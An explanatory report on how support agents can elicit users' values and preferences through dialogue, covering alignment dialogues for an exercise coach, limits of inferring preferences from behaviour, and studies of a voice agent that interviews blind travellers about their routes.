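# Eliciting a user's values and preferences through dialogue so that a support agent can act on them

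## What a support agent needs to know about its user, and why it might ask

A support agent is software that advises, reminds or acts for one person in pursuit of that person's goals. Examples include exercise coaches, medication reminders and navigation aids, and a general AI assistant becomes one whenever someone wants its help with their own plans. To help as the person wishes, the agent needs some information about what they want. Designers can get this information by recording the person's behaviour, giving them a questionnaire, or having the agent ask. This report is about agents that ask in conversation and store the answers so that they can act on them. Research on the subject draws on human-computer interaction, psychology and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

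*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of John, a fictional user who tells a support agent his ideal exercise schedule in their first conversation and asks for reminders. He later stops following the schedule, but the agent keeps sending the old reminders. In the paper's sample dialogue, John complains, and the agent asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so he asks for swimming and for suggestions in a more random order, and the agent agrees.

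The agent's user model is its stored representation of John, including his goals, abilities and circumstances. One of his goals is to exercise regularly. If he would rather swim than go for another run, that is a preference, a ranking of particular options. The preference may reflect a value, such as health or enjoyment, that he considers important in life and uses to judge many different choices. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, goals are often strategies for pursuing a value, and values are the criteria of choice that are "not merely instrumental". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, which makes a preference evidence about a value but a poor substitute for one. If the local pool closes,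 John's preference for swimming no longer helps the agent, but the value behind it still narrows down what to suggest instead.

For this reason the researchers want a semantic user model, one that explicitly represents concepts and the relations between them. In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2023), the conference version of the proposal, such a model can contain John's daily activities, how well he can perform them, and which values each activity promotes or demotes. One of the paper's scenarios shows why the relations matter. The agent suggests that John cycle to work for his health, and he does, but for the sake of the environment. The suggestion suits John even though the user model is wrong about his reason for following it. The agent might next suggest driving to a gym, and only then would anyone notice the error.

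### The alignment dialogue

Chen and colleagues define an alignment dialogue as one in which agent and user try to achieve or maintain alignment. They use the word for three kinds of match, between the agent's support and what the user needs or wants, between the user model and the user's view of himself, and between the user's behaviour and the behaviour he desires. The purpose is good support, and the user model is the means to it. Non-adherence, when the user does not meet a goal he set for himself, may call for a conversation.

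The researchers concentrate on the match between support and needs, the broadest of the three. The agent cannot inspect John's view of himself, so it can learn whether the other two hold only from what he tells it. A missed run is therefore ambiguous. John may be failing at a goal he still holds and could use more help or a different kind, or he may have given up the goal, in which case more reminders make matters worse.

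Support can go wrong because the agent reasons badly from correct information about John, because its user model was wrong from the start, or because the model was once right and something has since changed. Chen and colleagues list three things that change: the context (rain, a birthday party), the user's internal state (stress, fatigue, mood), and the behaviour the user desires, as when John tires of his schedule. Rain may only require a different suggestion for tonight, but if John's wishes have changed, the agent should revise its model. In some of the sample dialogues, the agent therefore asks John whether a lapse is a one-time exception.

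Either side can start the dialogue. The agent can do so when it detects non-adherence or other unexpected behaviour, or at a periodic check-in, and the user can do so whenever he wants to talk about his needs. They then discuss the help itself, in what is called a support conversation. John might reschedule or cancel his run, or the agent might try to persuade him to go. The dialogue can end there if John goes for the run or if further persuasion would only annoy him. Otherwise, the agent can move to a user-model conversation and ask about his underlying reasons. If John says he won't run because it is raining, a further question may reveal that he values comfort. The agent then updates the user model or drops the subject. The two conversations often overlap. For example, if John asks to swim from now on, his request changes both the support and the user model.

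The proposal leaves the hard decisions open, such as when persuasion becomes a nuisance. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), the dissertation that grew out of the proposal, describes how an agent could tell that it has asked enough as an unsolved problem. Asking too much is a problem because people who read the sample dialogues often disliked the questions about values.

### Asking, questionnaires and inference from behaviour

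Psychologists have good questionnaires for measuring values, but a support agent needs to know more than they record. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, for example, rests on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which began with ten values and now has nineteen. Everybody answers the same items, so researchers can compare people. But *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) cites critics who find such instruments incomplete and insensitive to context, and *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021) raises the question of whether an instrument designed for life in general suits the users of health apps. John's score for some broad value would not tell the agent whether that value has any bearing on Tuesday's run. A questionnaire at the start would also have recorded his old schedule, and his trouble began afterwards.

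Inferring John's preferences from his behaviour looks more promising, because the agent can keep doing it for as long as he uses it, without any extra effort from him. Economists call the preferences that a person's choices display "revealed preferences". The corresponding technique in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

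Language models let a system infer more about its user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns screenshots and other traces of computer use into plain-language propositions about the user's knowledge, beliefs and preferences, attaches a confidence to each, and keeps revising them. It can infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. John could read such propositions about himself and correct them, which weakens one argument for dialogue, Chen and colleagues' objection that models learned from data are opaque to the people they describe.

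Another objection is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a mathematical problem that better models do not remove. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the simplest case: if every action earns zero, then whatever a person does is optimal. The same paper notes that an observer can recover a fully rational person's reward function by designing a suitable series of tasks for them. People are not fully rational, though, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, for such agents, even favouring simpler explanations of behaviour is not enough to identify their preferences.

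*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will, and it turns R into a policy π, a rule that fixes what the person does in every situation. So p(R) = π, and an observer sees only π. Any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because some planner will turn it into π, for instance the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Even the opposite reward function, −R, is compatible. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wants R and pursues it perfectly behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse and gets it wrong every time.

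The result means that John, who stays in when it rains, may be good at pursuing comfort or bad at pursuing fitness, since his behaviour fits both. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π completely. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because some of the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, and the pair with the reversed reward function is about as simple as the true one. An agent that settles on one of the fitting explanations and acts on it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible. To do better, it needs assumptions about the person that it cannot get from observation.

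The theorem applies to asking as well, because speech is also behaviour. John's words are equally consistent with his being honest and with his always reporting the opposite of what he wants. Asking works because the listener assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their own wants, an assumption much easier to defend than a complete theory of John's weaknesses. Asking can also save the user effort. In an example from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning takes far less effort than making it yourself at eight for several days while the machine watches.

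How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that engineers who only want to imitate someone's behaviour don't need to infer the person's true preferences. A behaviour support agent does need them, because a coach that learned to imitate John would only learn to skip runs.

Chen and colleagues' central argument is that data about behaviour reflect what a person has done or is doing now, while people turn to a support agent because they want to do something else. Surveys of exercise suggest that many people are in this situation. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 survey of 1,670 students, about 24 per cent intended to exercise regularly in their leisure time but reported that they did not, while about 25 per cent neither intended to nor did. An agent that could see only who exercised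 would class all these students as inactive, though nearly half of them intended to exercise.

The gap between intention and behaviour also supports the other side. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and actual exercise, which means that intention accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in exercise. So if John says he wants to run four times a week, the agent learns something about his wishes but rather little about how often he will run. He may also be describing the person he would like to be. Chen concedes that people asked directly about their values can give incomplete or hypothetical answers, which may not reflect what they do.

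Chen addresses this by tying the question to a specific occasion. "Why didn't you go for your run this afternoon?" is less hypothetical than asking John to rank health against pleasure. This seems sensible, but it does not help when John is embarrassed to give his reasons or does not know them. In those cases, a record of his behaviour could correct his answer.

Chen and colleagues present dialogue as a complement to data. They conjecture a trade-off between privacy, effort and correctness. Users would like an agent that gets things right without tracking them or bothering them with questions, but such an agent is difficult if not impossible to build. The researchers leave it to further study whether users themselves see this as a trade-off.

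### What the user wants now and what he wants in the long run

Suppose the agent asks and John answers honestly. He has planned a run, but it is raining and he would rather stay in. He still wants to get fit. A perfectly accurate user model would contain both preferences, so the agent needs more than accuracy to decide what to do.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could be aligned with, and John's evening would depend on which of them his support agent was aligned with.

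| Target of alignment | What the agent would go by tonight | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | John's order to cancel the reminder | Literal obedience can defeat the point of an order, as King Midas found when all he touched turned to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant by the order, perhaps "not tonight" | People form intentions on bad information, or intend harm |
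| Revealed preferences | His record of staying in when it rains | People choose things that harm them, and those with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences he shows, and an informed person can still want something harmful |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for him, probably some exercise | An act can serve a person's interest and still be wrong |
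| Values | What he ought to do, by his own standards or his society's | Someone has to decide which values count, and who may choose them |

Gabriel favours principles that leave room for self-direction within limits, and is mainly concerned with what AI should do in a society whose members disagree about morality. Chen and colleagues set that question aside and deal only with one person's goals and values. Their five-item summary of the list omits informed preferences. This is unfortunate because that target comes closest to what people hire a coach for, which is help in doing what they would choose with a clear head. Of the targets, revealed preference has the least support. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that it is not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value.

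The proposal leaves the choice among the targets open. Chen and colleagues study how users want to talk about their needs, and they suggest that the outcome of the talk can help the agent determine the most appropriate support. This has some merit, because if the agent puts the conflict to John, he may settle it himself, perhaps with half an hour of exercise indoors. But the design of the dialogue already favours one side of the conflict. Letting John cancel with a single tap favours the present, while reminding him of his goal first favours the long run. The definition of misalignment doesn't settle the choice either, because it covers support that fails to match what the user "needs or wants". When needs and wants diverge, whether the support counts as misaligned depends on how one reads the "or".

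Chen's dissertation also covers harder cases of the problem, such as a user who wants help to exercise to a dangerous degree or to skip medication against medical advice. The agent could refuse, gently redirect the user or bring in a human expert. Chen lists these options but does not choose between them.

### Four tests of an elicited model

The easiest way to test a user model built from John's answers is to show him a summary and ask whether he approves. He will catch an error such as "skiing" for "swimming". He is less likely to notice what the conversation didn't cover, and he may accept any reasonable description of himself so that he can get on with his day.

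It is harder for a model to predict held-out judgements, choices or answers that the researchers have kept from it. They might ask John to pick one workout from each of twenty pairs, build the user model without those choices, and count how many it predicts correctly. The count means little without a baseline, such as guesses based on what most people choose. If those guesses do equally well, the researchers have learned nothing particular to John from their questions. The held-out choices may also be as hypothetical as the answers used to build the model, so a model that predicts them very well could still predict John's actual behaviour badly.

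A stronger test examines the choices the model leads to. The agent could draw up two plans for John's coming week, one with its model of him and one without, and John could pick one without knowing which is which. This tests the agent's reasoning as well as its information, which matters because an agent with an accurate model can still reason badly. The test is less reliable on the rainy evening, when John may well prefer the plan that requires less of him.

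The strongest test is whether John is better served over months of use than he would have been without the dialogue. It is the only one of the four that would detect an agent that understood him in January but no longer did by June. It is slow and expensive, and it returns us to Gabriel's list, because someone has to decide whether "better served" means more runs, better health or John's own judgment when he looks back.

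Chen's studies of alignment dialogues don't go nearly this far. They used simulated or imagined situations, and the dissertation states that it assumes, rather than shows, that such dialogues change behaviour. Because long-term outcomes are so hard to isolate and measure, Chen recommends that the next studies use intermediate measures: whether the advice seems relevant, whether users feel understood, and whether the updates to the user model are credible. These measures are worth having, but they are closer to checking whether John agrees with a summary than to checking whether he is fitter a year later.

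## A voice agent that asks blind travellers about their routes and values

A user may approve a summary of himself despite having misunderstood the questions it was based on. In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) looked for where such misunderstandings arise. They built a voice agent that interviews visually impaired people about their journeys and stores the answers in a semantic user model, and they tried it on 15 people in two small studies. The agent collects information a future navigation aid would need, but doesn't give directions itself.

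Blind travellers' needs vary widely. People who walk with a white cane need information to find a crossing, while people with a guide dog do not. Some will cross a street only at traffic lights, and others will never cross one with trams. Software that learns from the majority is likely to serve such people badly. Their past journeys are also a poor guide to their wishes, because many keep to routes they know even though they would like to try new ones. Both problems make the case for asking them unusually strong.

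### A tree of activities

The user model is a tree with an activity at the top, such as going to a restaurant. The next layer contains ways of doing it, such as taking the tram or walking. The layer below that contains the parts of each way, such as finding the tram stop. The layers can keep alternating, so "find the tram stop" would have its own ways below it, perhaps asking a passer-by or following the kerb. An activity never has both ways and parts directly beneath it. The researchers chose this rule to keep the structure simple, so that users could learn what to expect.

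The model attaches values and abilities to the tree. An activity can promote a value, demote it, or not affect it. The model also records where the traveller needs assistance, since that is where a support agent is most useful.

Suppose that Hana, a fictional traveller, wants to get to her favourite restaurant. In the form that the researchers used in their second study, her tree might look like this:

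- Go to the restaurant
  - Way: by tram (promotes time-management, demotes comfort)
    - Part: find the tram stop (help is crucial)
    - Part: get off at the right stop (help is useful)
  - Way: on foot (promotes health and independence, demotes safety)
    - Part: cross the main road (help is crucial)

Hana also rates the importance of each value from 1 to 10. If she gives safety a 9 and health a 3, a navigation aid has a reason to recommend the tram and can explain it to her. A program can look up each branch of the tree as a fact, so the tree is similar to a simple knowledge graph. But Berka and colleagues didn't build the navigation aid, and they don't give the rule it would need for weighing one value against another.

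### How the agent finds its next question

One program stores the tree and works out what is still missing from it, the "information gap". A second program turns the gap into a spoken question, interprets the answer, checks it with the user and sends it back. The first program then looks for the next gap, working down from the top activity to the ways of doing it, then to the values of those ways, and then to the parts.

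At the start, Hana's tree contains only the restaurant, so the agent asks for a way of getting there. She says "by tram" and confirms this when the agent repeats it and asks whether it is correct. The agent keeps asking for other ways until she says "that's all". The tram route has no values yet, so the agent asks which value it supports. Hana says "time-management". The agent repeats it, she confirms it, and the agent asks for another. When she has no more to add, the agent reads back the whole list and asks her to approve it. Then it asks which values the route works against.

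Much of the conversation consists of confirmation steps, called "grounding" in the research literature, in which the agent repeats an answer and asks whether it is right. In the sample dialogue from the second study, the agent takes four turns to record one promoted value, and two of them only confirm what the user has said. If the questions about demoted values follow the same pattern, a route with one promoted and one demoted value takes eight turns. Participants had to describe routes to two destinations.

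The first version was even slower. In its sample dialogue, a user says that searching for a tram stop affects independence. The agent asks the user to confirm this, asks whether the effect is positive or negative, asks the user to confirm that it is positive, and then reads back the complete entry for approval. The user has to say yes three times to record two pieces of information. Participants found this procedure slow and annoying, and Berka and colleagues suspect it was the main reason for the first version's poor usability.

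The agent's questions come from the tree, so users can understand them only if they know roughly which branch the agent has reached. The participants had to remember the tree because they could not look at a diagram of it, as a sighted user could.

### From a free interview to a restricted one

Seven native Czech speakers aged 32 to 69 took part in the first study. Speech recognition for Czech was unreliable at the time, so an experimenter in the room typed their words into the system verbatim. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" set-up because a person does the work of the machine. Participants chose their own activity, went into as much detail as they liked within 45 minutes, and could name anything as a value.

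Despite this freedom, most trees were shallow, and many activities had only one branch beneath them. A single branch adds no information, because the only way of doing an activity is the same activity reworded. Participants often began with an activity so specific that asking for more specific ways of doing it made no sense. Some may have felt they had to answer anyway, or may not have known that a branch could end.

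Berka and colleagues restricted almost every part of their second study. Its eight participants, aged 20 to 68, were also native Czech speakers, but they spoke English to the agent so that it could use Google's speech recogniser.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Language and input | Czech, typed by an experimenter | English, automatic speech recognition |
| Top activity | The user's choice | Going to the doctor and to a restaurant |
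| Depth of the tree | Up to the user, within 45 minutes | One layer of ways, one layer of parts |
| Word for the ways | "Concretizations" | "Routes" |
| Values | Any answer, for each activity where the user wants help | Seven fixed options, for routes only, with ratings of importance |
| Form of the answers | All ways, parts or values at once | One at a time |
| Tutorial | No | Yes |

The researchers compared the versions using the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 38.2 (unacceptable) to 59.7 (marginally acceptable). A typical system scores about 68. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 41 points. Two extra questions, about naturalness and confusion, don't clarify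 the comparison, because one of the published averages, 0.71, is below the minimum of the stated 1 to 5 scale.

The redesign probably did make the agent easier to use, since replacing a careful human typist with a speech recogniser, and the participants' native language with a foreign one, should if anything have lowered the scores. But these studies can't show which change helped. The improvement may have come mostly from the word "routes", the tutorial or the quicker confirmations, and the two groups also consisted of different people. Designers would have learned more about the effect of the list of values, for example, from an experiment that varied only the list.

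In a later project at Delft University of Technology, *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation* (Voorneveld, 2023), an agent asked 15 people aloud about everyday health choices, such as whether to drink water or something sugary. Voorneveld fixed the values as well as the choices, so participants didn't have to name a value or find their place in a tree. They only judged how each option affected each value, on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. The interface scored 76.7 on the same usability questionnaire. The participants were comfortable with technology and could look at their finished trees, and a person again stood in for the speech recogniser, so the score is weak evidence of how blind travellers would get on. It does show that spoken questions about values can be less tiresome than they were in Berka's first study.

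### How one misunderstanding leads to another

Berka and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that the user and the agent fail to understand each other in conversation, and they sort these failures into four levels. Three researchers developed the categories from the experimenter's notes and the participants' comments.

The most abstract level is the structure of the model and the dialogue. Some participants lost track of which activity the agent was asking about, or didn't see how values related to activities. The second study reduced this confusion but didn't eliminate it. When the agent asked how they would get to a destination, a few people gave its location instead.

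In the first study, participants also had trouble with the agent's concepts. They regularly named a part of an activity when the agent asked for a way of doing it, and many struggled with the word "value". One answer recorded the presence of a friend as a value that swimming promotes. The participant probably meant the reverse, that a friend's presence makes swimming more attractive. Others named something bad, such as fear, as a value. If an activity makes someone less afraid, he will say that it affects fear negatively, and the model will record that the activity demotes one of his values. An agent that relied on this entry would steer him away from an activity that calms him.

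People can also understand a question without knowing what form of answer the agent will accept. A participant who wanted help with every activity couldn't say "all of them" and had to list each one. In the second study, people listed several parts of a journey at once, though the agent could accept only one at a time, and some didn't know how to ask it to repeat the options.

The researchers added the last level, errors made by the system itself, after the second study. The recogniser transcribed "on foot" as "on food", "by foot" as "buy food", and "health" as "house" three times in a row. Sometimes it transcribed the words correctly but the program misinterpreted them. When someone began an answer with "Well maybe", the program treated the phrase as the name of an activity.

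These levels are connected. One participant in the first study who couldn't follow the structure also couldn't grasp the difference between ways and parts. The same person didn't realise that each value needed a positive or a negative sign, and tried to answer "both". Another misunderstood what the agent meant by assistance and replied in a form it couldn't process. In the second study, people who didn't know how to answer often gave long replies that the program misread, and some of these errors ended up in the user model. Berka and colleagues therefore advise designers to start with the model and its concepts and leave the conversational details for later. Users who understand what the agent is asking for should avoid many of the later problems.

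This is sensible advice, but the evidence for a one-way chain is weak. It is a few remarks by a few people, and they were not collected to test the direction of cause. In the first study, the researchers saw no case where trouble over how to answer led to trouble higher up the chain, but that study had no speech recogniser. If a user says "health" and the agent three times mishears it as "house" and rejects it, he might well start to doubt that he has understood what a value is.

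### Why users approved wrong entries

The confirmation step kept only some recognition errors out of the model. One participant rejected an activity called "well maybe", for example, but some participants approved false entries such as "on food". According to Berka and colleagues, they either missed the mistake or didn't want to bother correcting the agent.

A traveller can easily miss a recognition error when the agent reads an answer back. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), 12 blind and 12 sighted people dictated messages and listened to a synthetic voice read back what the software had recognised. Both groups found only about 40 per cent of the errors. The blind participants did no better, though the researchers had expected them to because they use screen readers and hear synthetic speech all the time. Most participants had said beforehand that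 finding such errors wasn't hard. Errors were harder to find in longer messages, so people may miss fewer of them in a two-word answer. But "on food" sounds so much like "on foot" that a traveller who expects to hear "on foot" probably will.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tried to make the errors easier to hear by slowing playback only when the speech recogniser's confidence score for a result was low. Listeners correctly judged whether a sentence contained an error in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent when playback was always slow and 80 per cent with ordinary playback. The difference between 85 and 80 per cent was not statistically significant. The 48 participants were sighted native speakers of English, so the result may not apply to people like Berka's participants.

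Rephrasing the user's answer may help more. If the agent replied "So you would walk to the restaurant?", Hana would have to check the meaning of her answer. An agent that had heard "on food" could not have produced that sentence, and she would have noticed whatever it said instead. Berka's agent mostly echoed the user, which makes a misheard answer hardest to tell from the correct one.

No playback method helps if the user hears a mistake and lets it pass. Correcting the agent adds turns to a conversation that already has too many, and the correction may also fail. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which people were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when they knew the other party was artificial. The participants who spoke with the voice agent also had little to lose,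 because no navigation aid was going to guide them based on their answers. Someone who relied on the agent every day might correct more of its mistakes.

Once a user has approved a false entry, for whatever reason, it looks more reliable than an unchecked one. This undermines the easiest test of a user model, asking the person whether it is right. Berka and colleagues asked this in the interviews afterwards, but they did not test whether the trees predicted the routes people would choose, or whether a navigation aid gave better advice with a tree than without one.

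### A free list of values or a fixed one

In the second study, participants chose from comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth, or said that none applied. The researchers based this list on earlier research on blind public transport users and on the free answers in the first study, which they translated by hand into broader terms. For example, "company of a friend" became socializing and "personal freedom" became independence. The list reduced the range of likely words for the recogniser and gave users an idea of what a value was. It seems to have helped, since participants who said something that wasn't on it usually gave a synonym that the program could match. Only the seven values could enter the model, which kept out words such as "house".

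There is also good evidence that people leave out much of what matters to them when asked an open question. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything relevant to choosing a school, a decision they had recently made, and then to tick what was relevant on a list of 28 objectives. The 62 students whose answers were usable ticked 13.6 on average, but had written down only 6.0 of these beforehand. About 71 per cent had left out at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest. These top-five omissions are hard to attribute to students ticking whatever sounded respectable, though that may have inflated the total number ticked.

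Unlike Berka's participants, though, these students had first answered freely and could add objectives that the list lacked. Earlier research on blind travellers had identified independence, confidence and safety as important values, but confidence is missing from the seven. The researchers also dropped "information access", reasoning that blind travellers want information for the sake of something else, usually time or safety. This is often true, but it would be worth knowing which one a traveller has in mind. Translating "company of a friend" into socializing raises a similar doubt, because a blind person on an unfamiliar street may want a sighted friend mainly for safety.

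A fixed list can hide confusion as well as prevent it. The researchers could tell something was wrong with "presence of a friend" because it was such an odd answer. With the list, the same participant might have said "socializing", a perfectly good value, and the reversed relation would have gone unnoticed. So participants in the second study may have seemed less confused about values partly because they had fewer ways to show their confusion.

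Multiple-choice questions are harder to answer in speech than on a screen because the listener has to remember the options. Some participants found even seven hard to remember, so a longer list would be more complete but less usable. One solution is to ask an open question first and then prompt for more. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given the names of categories, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important ones were missing. A voice agent could ask Hana what matters to her about walking, mention a few areas she hasn't touched on, and only then map her words to general values, with her approval.

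The whole redesign involves the same trade-off, in which a more expressive model can represent more of what a traveller means, but she is less likely to understand it. Berka and colleagues conclude that a general framework is useful for research, but each application should restrict it to what the task requires. The restrictions didn't seem to make users say less, since the restricted trees contained about as many activities as the free ones.

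The second version attaches values only to routes, because the researchers reasoned that the parts of a route are usually essential and so offer no choice. This restriction loses information that a count of activities doesn't capture. Hana's tree records that walking demotes safety and that she needs help at the main road, but not that the main road is the reason walking is unsafe. With that link, a navigation aid could look for a detour instead of only advising her to take the tram.

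### What a language model would change

Berka's agent matched each answer to a prepared set of examples. A current language model would remove most of the trouble users had with how to answer. It can interpret "all of them", accept five parts of a journey in one sentence, ignore "well maybe", and repeat the options however the user phrases the request. It would also recognise activities the designers had not foreseen. One participant mentioned looking for free seats in the restaurant, which Berka's program could not recognise because it was unrelated to travel.

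A language model can help with concepts but can't always settle them alone. It could flag that the presence of a friend is an odd thing for swimming to promote. But it would still have to ask whether the participant swims to see the friend or enjoys swimming more in company, because only the participant knows. If the model picked the likelier reading without asking, it would produce a tidy entry that might be wrong.

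The structure of the tree is a harder case. A language model could hide the tree from Hana, talk with her about her journeys in ordinary language and fill in the branches as she speaks. She would no longer need to know what a "part" is, and the designers could make the tree as expressive as they liked. But one of the researchers' reasons for asking questions aloud was transparency, since the user learns from the questions what the system represents about her. She would learn much less from an ordinary conversation. The agent would have to explain the finished tree, or at least the parts that affect its advice, so Hana would still face the difficulty of understanding it at the end of the conversation. That seems a better time, because the agent could then explain the tree with examples she had given.

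Speech recognition has improved since 2022, but less for some speakers than for others. According to *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), two open recognisers that get 2 to 3 per cent of words wrong on a standard English test got about 38 per cent wrong on Nepali-accented English. The recordings differ in more than accent, so accent may not explain the whole gap. Recognition errors can still do harm when a language model interprets the transcript. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested banking assistants on regional British accents and found a correlation of −0.93 between the share of misheard words and the accuracy of the language model's actions. A good model should guess that a traveller going to a restaurant "on food" means "on foot", but it has no such clue when the recogniser replaces one plausible street name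 with another.

Users may still approve mistakes when an agent understands language better, and a good conversation may make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a text-based assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. People who had answered questions accepted 52 per cent of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They also accepted more of the sound recommendations, and this extra trust was partly justified because their recommendations fit their preferences better. But they spent less time reading, and they were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the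 decision the assistant had asked about than in one it had not. This suggests that people check less carefully where they feel understood.

A language model can introduce a fault that Berka's agent did not have. Berka's agent checked each answer with the user before treating it as settled, which was tedious, but assistants that write their own notes about a user can lose track of what the user agreed to. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four of the smaller, cheaper language models histories in which an assistant had proposed a standing arrangement and the user had either accepted or ignored it. When the occasion for it came up weeks later, the assistant should have acted if the user had accepted the proposal and asked if the user had ignored it. No model got both right in more than 23 per cent of the matched pairs with any of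 the memory systems tested. One model scored 7 per cent when the researchers supplied the proposals alone, and 41 per cent when they added a note of whether the user had accepted each one. For Hana's tree, this would mean storing with each branch whether she said it herself, agreed to it when asked, or merely failed to object.

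## Asking people why they did not keep to their health goals

The blind travellers in Berka's studies often misunderstood the agent's questions, but the questions were harmless, since few people mind saying how they get to a restaurant. A health coach that asks its user why he skipped a run is asking about a failure. He may feel guilty, or feel that the coach has no business asking, and then give a respectable reason instead of the real one or stop using the coach. Chen and colleagues first showed people written conversations between an agent and its user, and later had people talk to a chatbot about their own goals. The difference between the two studies' results suggests which part of such a conversation people object to.

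### Reading conversations about somebody else

Thirteen adults, with an average age of 26, took part in two online focus groups of about an hour and a half each. Chen and colleagues gave them six scenarios about John, a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure. In one, John doesn't want to run because it is raining, and in another because he has had a tiring day at work. In the others, he plans pizza and beer for his birthday, gets bored with his exercise schedule, cycles to work for a reason the agent hasn't guessed, and resists an agent that keeps telling him to go to the gym. Each scenario came with one or two versions of the conversation that followed. The participants imagined themselves as John and discussed what they liked and disliked.

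The versions differed in how far the agent pursued John's reasons. In the shorter conversation about rain, the agent learns that John won't run in it, suggests cycling, learns that he won't do that either, and settles on exercise at home. In the deeper one, the agent asks why he doesn't want to run in the rain. John says he would get wet, which isn't comfortable. The agent then asks, "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" John says no and explains that indoor exercise would give him both. They again settle on exercise at home.

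Most participants preferred the agent not to probe. They found the deeper questions annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood their purpose. One said the conversation "just gives me guilt". Others preferred probing, including one who chose a version because it "tries to understand my reasoning".

Participants reacted especially badly when the agent mentioned values. When John announces his birthday menu, the agent in one version replies that it knows enjoyment is also important to him. The researchers meant this as an acknowledgement, but participants found such remarks sarcastic or passive-aggressive, and felt judged. In another scenario, the agent asks John whether convenience is important to him, so that it can register this in the system if it is. One participant couldn't see why the agent would ask this. Participants also found it weird when the agent asked whether a lapse was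 a one-time thing.

The participants were much happier with the support conversation, which helped John immediately, than with the user-model conversation, which they disliked. In the support conversation, they preferred an agent that offered to move his workout to another day over one that let him skip it. Their dislike of the user-model conversation is a problem for the whole proposal, because the agent needs that conversation to improve its support. Many of them asked why the system couldn't just learn from their behaviour, but one participant disliked the impression that it "keeps noticing everything I'm doing".

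Wording also mattered. "Unhealthy food" sounded like a judgement, and the "bland diet" that the agent proposed to make up for the party sounded like a punishment. One participant said they would uninstall the app if the pushy agent carried on after a clear request to stop. Other preferences conflicted. One person wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days, while another wanted it to move the workout to a better day without asking. Chen and colleagues concluded from these remarks that an agent should respond to lapses with empathy, offer alternatives and explain its suggestions with facts. They also recommended adapting the agent's style to the person, since one participant wanted to choose between a tough trainer and a very empathetic one.

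### What the scripts could not show

The focus groups produced a useful list of things that can go wrong, but no estimate of how often they do. There were few participants, all of similar age, and the researchers didn't count opinions. In a group discussion, one person's complaint can also prompt another's, which helps to collect objections but makes it hard to tell how many people would have raised them alone.

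A more serious limit is that the agent never asked the participants anything. Somebody in their twenties who reads about a salesman with high blood pressure hasn't set a goal, missed a run or had to think of an answer. Any guilt such a reader reports is a forecast of what a user would feel, and it could be wrong in either direction. A person who wants help may welcome a question that looks intrusive on the page, while a question that looks mild may hurt someone who has just failed for the third time in a week. Chen and colleagues accept that their results can't support a general theory of how these dialogues affect users, and call for studies in which people experience the conversation as it unfolds.

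The scripts also did not show the benefit of the deeper questions. Both conversations about the rain end with the same workout, so John seems to have answered the extra questions for nothing. The benefit would come after the one conversation a reader sees, perhaps on a freezing but dry evening, when an agent that knew only about the rain would send him out to run.

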